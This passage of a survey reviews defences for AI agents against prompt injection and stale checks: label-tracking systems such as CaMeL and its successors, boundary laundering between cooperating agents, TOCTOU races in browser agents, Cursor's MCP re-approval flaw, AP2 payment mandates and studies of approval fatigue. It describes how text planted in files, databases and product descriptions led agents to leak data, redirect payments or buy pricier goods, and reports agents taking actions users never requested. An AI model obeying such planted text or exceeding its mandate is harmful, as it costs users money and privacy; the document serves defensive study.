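The same is true when an assistant saves information for later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the agent saves the account number without its label, Tuesday's payment appears to rely on the agent's own records. SPA stores the label with the value and shows later planners only a description of what it has stored. It also checks the whole program before running any of it, whereas CaMeL may refuse a call after earlier steps have taken effect. SPA stopped every attack on AgentDojo and all but 0.2% on a version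 with linked requests. On the original benchmark, its label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because ordinary tasks so often act on outside information.

Labels that spread too little are a security problem, and Garby and colleagues found several such cases in CaMeL. An untrusted value could count as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string. A more subtle leak can occur when the program leaves a variable unchanged. Suppose it changes a variable if the user's bank balance is low and otherwise leaves it alone. An unchanged variable then shows that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, so this one remains marked as public.

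Such errors are hard to find by testing. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels follow every flow of this kind. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the compiler of an existing language, Scala, which rejects a program before it runs if it could send secret data to the wrong place. With this check, no secret reached the agent's output in 262 trials with two models. Without it, secrets leaked in 2 of 131 trials with one model and 11 of 131 with the other.

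### Requests to follow someone else's instructions

Some users ask an assistant to do whatever a document says, such as paying the bill in a file or completing the tasks on a list. The privileged model can't plan the steps without knowing what the document contains. According to Costa and colleagues, the right steps depend on such content in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

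A program can handle some of these cases by including several branches and letting the document determine which one runs. An attacker can then choose among the branches, which researchers call *branch steering*, but can't add a new one. The protection this gives depends on what the branches do. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then use any tool, and two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

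*Endorsement* accepts the risk more openly, by marking a particular untrusted value as trusted for a particular purpose. Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, writes its endorsements into the program before it reads anything from outside, so an attacker can't ask for one. With GPT-5.2 and label checks on, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill.

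No label could have distinguished the two bills, because they came from the same place. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocks the attack but also blocks payment of the real bill. For payments, asking the user to confirm is worth the interruption.

### Fewer questions for tired approvers

CaMeL and FIDES can both ask the user for approval instead of refusing an action. Willison warned in 2023 that people who get too many of these requests learn to click "OK" without reading them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this limitation, along with the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

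The best reply so far comes from Microsoft. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many agents on the market already ask before every consequential action, so a fair comparison should count questions as well as completed tasks. For n tasks, they define

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) / n.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that an agent completes without asking for approval. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, TCR@0 on AgentDojo was 24.3% for an agent that always asks, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals for the tasks it completed and FIDES about 37, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

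Prudentia asks the user fewer questions partly because it asks about data instead of actions. If an email lists ten things to do, Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email and then carry out all ten. Each answer then matters more, because an item planted by an attacker would be carried out along with the other nine. The results also assume that users recognise an attack when the agent asks about it. Kolluri and colleagues expect the labels to make the questions clearer, for instance by showing where a value came from, but they haven't tested this on people.

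### When one agent instructs another

A label also has to stay with the text when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. One agent read the database. The coordinating agent had the result summarised and put the summary into a message asking the third agent to send it to Julie. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, including an instruction that someone had planted in the database, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

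Each agent had followed its own rules, but the text lost its label as it passed between them, much as Grok's translation did on its way to Bankrbot. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that it can happen in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can use a tool's result in their instructions to each other.

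Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels. Instructions go in a message that the next agent's privileged model reads, and anything derived from a tool goes in labelled variables that model can't see. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL, which was tested against 4,745 attacks. On the professional tasks, the extra rule lowered the completion rate by 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

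This is the strongest security result among the 2026 successors, but GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of the benchmark's attacks without any protection, so the benchmark is too easy for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also set no policies, so the result shows only that no attacker changed what the agents did, not that the agents would reject a planted address.

### Text that misleads the reader

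All these systems control what untrusted text can make a tool do, but they can't ensure that the text is true. An email can still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, which the assistant then shows to the user even though every label is correct. Costa and colleagues call this a *text-to-text* attack, and their policies don't cover it. A stricter policy could bar untrusted text from messages, but the assistant could then no longer summarise emails from outside the company.

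A false summary can also lead to an action if the user believes it. In his 2023 proposal, Willison imagined an email that makes the quarantined model encode private text and tell the user to paste it into a website to see a funny picture. This attack doesn't misuse the assistant's tools, because the user copies the text. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but he suggested using it here to warn the user. An occasional false alarm would do little harm, since a warning doesn't block anything.

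## TOCTOU-Bench and browser agents: when the world changes after the check

CaMeL's labels record where a value came from, but not whether it is still true. An assistant may see in a shared calendar that Thursday at noon is free. If a colleague takes the slot while the model is deciding what to do, the assistant may still book a delivery for that time, even though every label is correct and nobody has attacked the system.

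This is the same TOCTOU gap as in the file-system examples, but it lasts much longer. An ordinary program usually acts within a tiny fraction of a second of its check, whereas an agent has to send what it has read to a model and wait for a reply. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent that uses screenshots and clicks to operate a desktop computer. Over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the delay between screenshot and click averaged 6.5 seconds, and the longest was 13.2 seconds.

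### A reply about a coffee mug

For *Mind the Gap*, Derek Lilienthal and Sanghyun Hong put together a set of tasks called TOCTOU-Bench. In one of them, a user asks an agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug, and to reply there that the mug is in the meeting room. The paper's log shows these steps:

1. The agent lists the channels.
2. The model takes 1.07 seconds to choose the next step, and the agent then reads the messages in four channels.
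3. The model takes another 0.82 seconds and proposes a reply in the channel called "random".

Reading the messages took only 0.07 seconds, so the model accounted for nearly all of the two seconds between listing the channels and proposing the reply. If Alice finds her mug and deletes the question in that time, the agent still answers it. This is harmless, but an agent that reads an invoice and then pays it has the same gap, and the sender might correct the amount in between.

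### What the benchmark counts

Lilienthal and Hong started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls. They labelled a task vulnerable if an earlier call in its reference sequence reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. By this rule, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

The 85% share measures how common the pattern is, not how often it causes trouble, because the experiment didn't change any data between calls to see what the agent would do. The label also doesn't account for how likely a change is or how much harm it could cause, so a stale reply about a mug counts as much as a stale payment. Deciding what a later call "assumes" takes judgement, and the paper reports no comparison between independent labellers.

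They then tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| Defence | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's prompt | Vulnerable plans among the 66 tasks | 55 before, 53 after |
| Monitoring the sequence of tools | Share of vulnerable sequences caught | 25% on reference plans, 14% on the agent's own plans |
| Fusing two tools into one step | Average time between the two calls in Slack tasks | 1.70 seconds before, 0.07 after |
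| All three together | Share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence | 12% before, 8% after |

In prompt rewriting, a model turns a request such as "check whether the file exists, then open it" into a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This barely helped, and the difference of two plans could be chance. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the tasks were too explicit to leave the planner much choice. Another likely reason is that rewording a request doesn't give the agent a tool that can check and act in one step.

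GPT-4o read the descriptions of every pair of tools and marked the pairs that could form a risky check followed by a use. Software then monitored the agent for those pairs while it worked. The monitor missed most vulnerable sequences because a tool's description doesn't show what the user is trying to do.

The monitor does seem to have raised few false alarms. The paper gives its AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

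AUC = (1 + share caught − false-alarm rate) / 2.

The reported scores of 0.62 and 0.57 therefore imply a false-alarm rate close to zero. But with only about ten harmless tasks, a monitor that wrongly flagged 20% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-ten chance of flagging none.

The combined result is the hardest to interpret. Before any defence, 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable, yet the paper counts only 12% of executed runs as vulnerable and doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may include only the sequences that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 of 66 is 12%. If so, the drop to 8% could mean that the monitor flagged fewer sequences, not that fewer were vulnerable. Either way, the improvement is about three tasks.

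### Why a shorter gap is still a gap

When the monitor recognises a risky pair, the *tool fuser* replaces the second call with a combined tool that runs both calls without returning to the model in between. This makes accidental changes much less likely to matter. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of w seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−λw).

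If a calendar changes once every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes between the check and the action is about 1 in 350 for a gap of 1.70 seconds and about 1 in 8,600 for a gap of 0.07 seconds.

However, an attacker who controls the server the agent reads from can make a change as soon as the read request arrives, rather than relying on chance. A program can easily do that in 0.07 seconds.

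Fusing tools also has a more basic problem. In the mug example, the monitor flagged listing the channels and sending a message as the risky pair, so the combined tool listed the channels again and immediately sent the reply. It didn't reread the messages, and the model never looked at the new list.

In another logged task, the agent reads a colleague's blog and posts the colleague's hobby on the company website. The combined tool reads the blog again, then posts the text that the model wrote after the earlier reading. If the colleague had changed the hobby from hiking to chess between the two readings, the website would still say hiking. The measured gap would be 0.07 seconds, but the post would be based on the earlier reading.

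### Ten agents on changing web pages

A web page can change at any moment, and the agent's owner usually has no control over it. In Rashidi's survey, only one other paper is mainly about TOCTOU races in agents. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that can use a browser. They built nine pages that change on a schedule and added five real websites, including the home pages of eBay and Amazon. The changes were of three kinds:

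- **Layout.** A carousel of advertisements moves on, or a pop-up appears where the agent is about to click.
- **Values.** The user wants a plane ticket for at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy.
- **Time limits.** A login code expires before the agent submits it.

Seven agents failed all 14 cases, and the other three failed nine each, for 125 failures in 140 combinations. The three better agents passed every layout case because they refer to page elements rather than screen positions. If an advertisement pushes a button down the page, the reference still leads to the button, while a click at the old position lands on the advertisement. Unix programs gain the same advantage by using a file descriptor instead of a path name. But an element reference doesn't help when the price of the plane ticket changes, because it still leads to the same button.

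The study doesn't show how often pages change between plan and action. The pages built for the study changed in every run, and Jiang and colleagues picked the real sites because their content changes. The 125 failures therefore show what happens when something relevant changes, and the failure rate in everyday browsing could be much lower. Some cases are also very strict. An agent that reports a share price fails if the price changes before it answers, as would a person reading the price out over the phone.

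### Checking just before the click

Jiang and colleagues added a defence to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI. While the model plans, built-in browser functions record changes to the page's elements, text and layout. The agent checks this record just before acting. If the record is empty, the agent goes ahead; otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run failed. Failures fell from 100% of cases to none. A prompt that warned the agent about changing pages made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds the model typically needs.

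A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and an attacker schedules one change to the page. The chance that it lands in a remaining gap of w seconds is at most

w / (b − a).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attacker did much worse in practice, succeeding in two of 1,000 attempts with a fixed time and three of 1,000 with a random one. This assumes the page cannot detect when the agent is about to act.

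The drop to zero failures is little help in judging how much the protection disrupts users' tasks. Something relevant changed in all 14 cases, so an agent that stopped at every change would pass them all. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the protected agent finished. Stopping when a login code has expired, for instance, doesn't log the user in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, also interrupt the agent. If a page has a carousel that moves every five seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds might never be able to click.

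Xu built a similar check for desktop agents, which compares a new screenshot with the old one in less than 0.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Even a rate of 5% per click would interrupt 64% of tasks with 20 clicks. The check also cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the screen changes outside the area around the click. On an ordinary display, that is about 64 by 64 pixels, so a small animated advertisement could be enough. The check missed nearly every invisible change, because a page can change what a button does without changing how it looks.

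A browser can run the check closer to the action than software outside it can. The source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, describes a final check that the live page still matches the agent's last observation. According to a comment in the code, the check is synchronous, so the live state can't change between the check and the start of the action. This is probably as close to the action as a browser can check without a way to freeze the page. The check still can't detect a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the page.

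### Four remedies and their limits

| Remedy | When it works | When it is impossible | Cost to ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indivisible operation | The service making the change can test the condition in the same step | The service offers only a "buy" button, or the condition depends on another system | A crude test blocks actions that are still safe |
| A frozen copy for both check and action | The action needs only the content | The action must affect the live thing, such as a calendar or a shop | The agent misses later corrections |
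| A lock | Everyone who can change the thing has to respect the lock | Somebody else controls the thing, as with a web page | Other people and programs wait |
| A fresh check at the moment of use | Software can observe what matters just before acting | The relevant change is invisible to the software | Harmless changes cause interruptions, and a small gap remains |

An indivisible operation is the best of these options where a service offers one. If an airline's server accepts an order to buy a ticket for at most $600, it can compare the price and sell the ticket in one step, so the agent's delay no longer matters. Stockbrokers have long accepted such orders for shares. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers do something similar, carrying out a click only if the page still meets a condition the agent supplied.

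A frozen copy works well for documents. If the caterer sends a link to a quote, the system can download the file once, have the guard check it, and give the model that same copy. A fingerprint of the file can also tie a person's approval to that exact version. But if the caterer corrects the price an hour later, the assistant will use the old price. And the assistant can't reserve a slot in a real calendar by working on a copy of it.

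### Which changes should stop an action

Databases have offered indivisible operations for decades, so the main question there is what to test. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several tests on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. In each trial with a change, another program altered the data just before the agent's write, the worst possible moment.

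| Test before writing | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| A separate check, then the write | 100% | 0% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| This record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The stated conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The last three tests were part of the write itself. The separate check gave no protection when the change came directly after it. But when changes came at random times, it let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so a developer could test it for weeks and conclude that it works.

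Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) illustrate why the choice of test matters in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. An agent proposes a refund of £80 under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. If the customer's display name changes or the limit drops to £90, the refund is still fine. If the limit drops to £50, or another worker issues the refund, the agent must not go ahead. In their experiment, a system that started again after any change replanned all 84,000 safe actions. Their own system, which rechecks only the conditions that a change affects, made no mistakes in 210,000 runs. But those runs repeated just 15 cases, with conditions written by developers, so the result doesn't show that developers will think of every condition that matters.

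Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the stated conditions left out, and the condition test missed all of them. For example, it checked that someone had approved a new role but not whether the approval had expired. The test for any change to the record caught three of the five, including the expired approval. This second test is a useful fallback for rare and dangerous actions, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm.

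The other two dangers involved data outside the record, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. To prevent these errors, Zheng and colleagues made both programs lock the file's record before checking or changing anything. This stopped every unsafe deletion and added only about 0.2 milliseconds. Such a lock can't cover a permission held in another company's system. When their test program checked permission in a separate service before writing, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe.

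The software itself should also track which version of a record the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues had the model supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some small models often gave the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the changed record.

### Locks that last as long as a thought

A lock causes little delay if a program holds it for a few milliseconds, but an agent may need to hold it for minutes. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran ten pairs of tasks in which two agents needed the same data. When each agent locked what it read until it had finished, there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial on average. In a deadlock, each agent waits for something the other has locked, so one has to give up and start again. With this locking, running two agents at once was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other.

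Letting both agents work freely and restarting one after a conflict took longer than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because the restarted agent had to repeat its reasoning.

CoAgent's method tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens, but in 5% of trials the agent misjudged whether a change mattered. The method also relies on undoing some actions. A sent email or payment can't be undone, just as a chatbot can't take back text that someone has already read, so CoAgent holds such actions until the agents ahead in the order have finished.

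A company that controls its own database can avoid most of this by running the model without holding a lock and testing the conditions as part of the final write. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, that write took about 0.2 milliseconds. On someone else's website, an agent can only check again before acting, and for a large purchase it should also ask the user to confirm the final price.

The agent also needs to know why the system blocked an action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with blocked actions that were no longer safe to repeat. The models tried again in 48% of cases when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, but in 1.6% when it named the failed condition and gave the current value.

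## Approvals that outlive what was approved: Cursor's tool settings and payment mandates

A user's confirmation is also a check, and like any other check it can go out of date. An agent may click a button ten seconds after reading a page, but an approval saved in a program's settings can stay in force for months.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a flaw of this kind until July 2025. It connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an application list the tools a server offers and call them. A settings file lists the servers and the commands that start them, and Cursor required developers to approve a server before using it. Teams often share this file with their code, so a colleague can edit it after everyone has approved the servers it lists.

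The official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, is MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). In versions 1.2.4 and earlier, an attacker with write access to the shared code or to files on the developer's computer could replace the command behind an approved server, and Cursor would run the new command without warning the developer or asking for approval again. When the record appeared, its assessment listed no known exploitation.

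Tenable, a security company, identifies Cursor's design error as tying the approval to the server's name instead of its contents, much as some Unix programs check a file by its path name.

Check Point Research reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version on 29 July. In Check Point's tests of that version, Cursor prompted the developer to accept or reject any change to the settings, even an added space.

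The repair covers the settings file but not everything the file refers to. If a command starts the newest version of a program, the program's publisher can change what runs without changing the settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar problem with prompts that show only a short command to run a script, where approving the command also approves any code inside the script. To close this gap, the approval would have to cover the program's contents as well.

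### What a payment mandate covers

Payments need a tighter link between an approval and what was approved, because few people would accept an approval that let a shop change the price afterwards. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by AI agents. It uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed authorisations. The signature lets anyone who receives a mandate check who signed it and whether its contents have changed since.

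AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for those goods. The two are linked by a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

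| Mandate | What the signature covers |
|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant's own signed checkout, with items, quantities and prices, and a hash of it |
| Payment | The same hash, the payee, the amount and currency, and the payment method |

Both can also include creation and expiry times. AP2's *Glossary* relates this to dynamic linking, an existing payments requirement that ties a customer's authentication to details such as the amount and payee.

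If the user is present, they review the finished checkout and sign both mandates on a *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary software controls without any language model. If the user will be away, they sign *open* mandates in advance, which set limits and name the agent's key. The agent later uses that key to sign the finished, or *closed*, mandates, and each recipient checks them against the limits.

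The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is a purchase of shoes for $199. The user has allowed up to $200, at one named merchant, within one hour. If the merchant raised the price to $205, the payment would exceed the limit. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* includes the merchant's 30-day return policy in the signed checkout. If the merchant issued a new checkout with a shorter return period, the old mandate's hash would no longer match it, and the merchant would have to reject the mandate.

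### A valid signature on somebody else's choice

The signatures show that the user or the agent approved this checkout, but not why the agent picked these shoes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested whether text in a merchant's product description could influence that choice. They used AP2's sample shopping agent for purchases made with the user present, with synthetic accounts and payment details.

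Text in the description made the agent look up another user's payment method in 90% of 50 trials and put together a cart that didn't match the displayed products in 56% of 50. In 73.3% of 90 trials on a newer model, a false factual claim in the description made the agent choose the more expensive of two suitable products. The first two rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording, so they apply to an attacker who has had time to refine the text. In the first round, they were 32% and 14%.

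The third case is the hardest to prevent. Every entry in the cart is correct, because the shop did display that product at that price. A user who reviews the checkout sees nothing wrong, because it doesn't show the cheaper product that would also have been suitable. Seventeen Google models followed the false claim in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials, while Claude Opus 5 followed it in only 1.2%. But a payment protocol can't rely on shoppers having a resistant model, because its owner doesn't decide which models they use.

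AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* accepts that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandates to keep the damage small, but the sample agent that Louck and colleagues tested leaves those limits empty. The agent also looks up payment methods before a cart exists, so no mandate can restrict that step.

### Binding the cart to what the shop displayed

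Louck and colleagues' own defence, A-VIP, mostly avoids judging the merchant's text. It works in four steps:

1. **Payment details.** The agent can no longer name the user whose payment method it wants. It sends the number of the current session and receives a token that works once. The token is valid only for that session, cart and merchant, and only for a short time. If the user edits the cart, the agent has to request a new token.
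2. **The displayed products.** When the shop shows its products, software records each one's identity, price and currency.
3. **The cart.** Before payment, software checks that every item and price matches the recorded display, that the quantity is no more than the user asked for, and that the lines add up to the total. It also checks that the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product, and rejects mandates that someone has already used.
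4. **The spending prompt.** If the agent picked a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one, and the user set no budget, the user has to confirm the purchase.

A separate scanner looks for instructions in the merchant's text, but only as an additional safeguard.

| Part of the defence | Effect on attacks | Cost to honest purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Session token | Blocks lookups of other users by design | None expected |
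| Cart checks | Rejected all 7 kinds of altered cart | Refused none of 68 consistent carts |
| Spending prompt | Appeared for all 68 carts with a steered choice | Appeared for 16 of 16 requests without a budget and 0 of 8 with one |
| Text scanner | Flagged all 24 test attacks and blocked 96% | False alarms on 0 of 1,000 ordinary carts, but 12% of 50 more varied texts |

The first two parts are convincing because they depend on identity checks and arithmetic. The zero for wrongly refused carts deserves some caution, because it comes from 68 carts produced by the third attack, not from a sample of real purchases. With so few carts, the true rate could be as high as 5.3%. The checks allow for tax, shipping and discounts if they are on separate lines that the shop displayed or the user authorised, so a shop that reveals its delivery fee only at the end would presumably fail them.

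AP2's own limits would also have helped if the sample agent had used them. When Louck and colleagues applied them to the results of 27 models, a list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a spending limit set at the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated prices. The spending limit didn't stop any of the 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed, but the cart checks catch those.

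The spending prompt is weaker than its score of 68 out of 68 suggests. It appears whenever the agent chooses a more expensive product than necessary, and every attack in the test made the agent do that, so the prompt was bound to appear every time. Nobody measured how many users would refuse the purchase after seeing it. Louck and colleagues also state that setting a budget removes the extra prompts without reducing coverage. This seems too optimistic. If the user allows $200 and an attack steers the agent from shoes at $120 to shoes at $190, the budget counts as permission and no prompt appears.

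Like other guards, the scanner flagged some harmless text and missed some attacks. On 50 varied harmless texts, its strict false-alarm rate was 12% (95% interval 5.6% to 23.8%), and a separate rate for added friction was 6% (2.1% to 16.2%). Most of the errors involved Hebrew policy text, code samples or numbered tutorials. The scanner also missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding because it had no decoding step. Louck and colleagues didn't test text with several layers of encoding. When language models rewrote the attacks after seeing the scanner's verdicts, 79% of the texts meant to alter the cart got past it.

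None of this affects the cart checks, which, like a destination allow-list, never read the text. They take only about 0.04 milliseconds per cart. The session token is harder to introduce because both the company that holds the payment details and the merchant's payment processor must change their systems.

### An approval record for one payment

An assistant with other tools can use a similar design. Suppose the office manager approves a payment of €480 to the caterer. Software outside the model creates a record

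R = (H(canon(a)), v, p, u, e, n),

where a stands for the arguments of the tool call, canon puts them into canonical form and H is a hash function. The other fields are in the table.

| Field | In this example | A later change that invalidates the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the arguments, H(canon(a)) | €480.00, the caterer's account number, invoice 118 | Someone alters the amount or the account number |
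| Tool version, v | Payment tool 3.2 | An update changes how the tool sends money |
| Policy version, p | Payment rules 14 | The company lowers its limit for such payments |
| Requester, u | The manager's assistant | Another agent presents the record |
| Expiry time, e | 15 minutes after the approval | The assistant waits until the next day |
| Single-use number, n | A long random number | The assistant sends the payment a second time |

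The software signs the record or stores it where the model can't change it. When the assistant calls the payment tool, the gate computes the hash again from the arguments of that call and compares all the fields. It pays only if everything matches, the time hasn't run out and nobody has used the number. Checking the number and marking it as used must be one indivisible step, or two copies of the request could both pass. If the connection fails after the payment, the assistant also needs a safe way to retry. For its tokens, A-VIP stores the first result and returns it to anyone who repeats the same request.

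The canonical form prevents some pointless refusals. Many tools receive their arguments as JSON, a text format in which spaces and field order usually don't matter. UCP (2026), a commerce protocol that works with AP2, therefore requires programs to write JSON in one standard way before they sign it. If Cursor did the same with its settings, adding a space would not require a prompt. But the canonical form must keep every difference that matters to the tool. If it ignored capitalization and the tool didn't, two different files could have the same hash.

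There are also changes that the record cannot detect:

- The caterer cancels the lunch, or a colleague pays the invoice by another route. The arguments are still the same, so the gate needs a fresh check of the invoice just before it pays.
- One of the arguments is only a name. If the manager approves sending "quote.pdf", the hash covers those nine characters, and somebody can still replace the file. The record should include a hash of the file itself.
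- A company that runs the tool on its own servers changes the software but keeps the version number.

The record also cannot show whether the approval was sensible. If the caterer's invoice was false from the start, the hash only protects it from later changes. The manager may also have seen something different from what the software hashed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes earlier work in which the action a user approved differed from the one the system executed. If a model writes the approval prompt, it might describe a payment to the caterer while the arguments contain another account. Ordinary software should therefore produce the prompt directly from the arguments, which is the purpose of AP2's trusted surface.

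### When people stop reading

Strict records create more prompts. A developer with ten approved servers that each change their settings once a month would get 120 new prompts a year, probably all for harmless updates. An assistant that needs a record for every action would ask far more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for the careless clicking that Willison warned about.

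The best evidence is from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of this programming assistant approve 97% of its permission prompts, which is weak evidence by itself because most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

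The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace the prompts. That check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 commands that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. At one company, Gusto, the check refused at least one command in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many refusals were justified.

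Fatigue is probably not the whole explanation, since people don't necessarily answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the unrequested actions. Another group could set rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that went through was 20 points higher. Most of that group's rules told the agent to ask, and people then approved what it asked for.

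Smaller or less direct studies mostly agree with Anthropic's. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. That fits habit better than justified trust, though some reviewers may have had good reason to relax. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful and clicking through familiar prompts.

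These results make Cursor's repair look weaker, because asking again after a change stops an attack only if the developer refuses, and at the testers' rate about one in seven would refuse. The comparison is rough. Prompts about changed settings are much rarer than prompts about commands, and there seems to be no direct study of how people respond to them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. They seem to read the plans, though they may reject one because they want a different feature, not because they see a danger.

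Approving a range instead of an exact value, as AP2's open mandates allow, can avoid many prompts. With a limit of €500, a correction of the caterer's bill from €480 to €485 would need no new approval, but a thief who controls the amount could add up to €20 to the original bill. *Options, Not Clicks* tested lasting permissions with a stated boundary, such as one folder. Participants granted these 3.5 times as often as the usual unlimited permissions, so the system could ask less often without giving the agent free use of a tool.

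Another way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect the rest of the computer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing works for commands that stay inside the closed environment, but a payment has to go outside it.

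For settings like Cursor's, the editor could compare canonical forms and ask for approval again only when a command, its arguments or a server's address has changed. The prompt should show the old and new commands side by side, so that the developer reads one line instead of a whole file.
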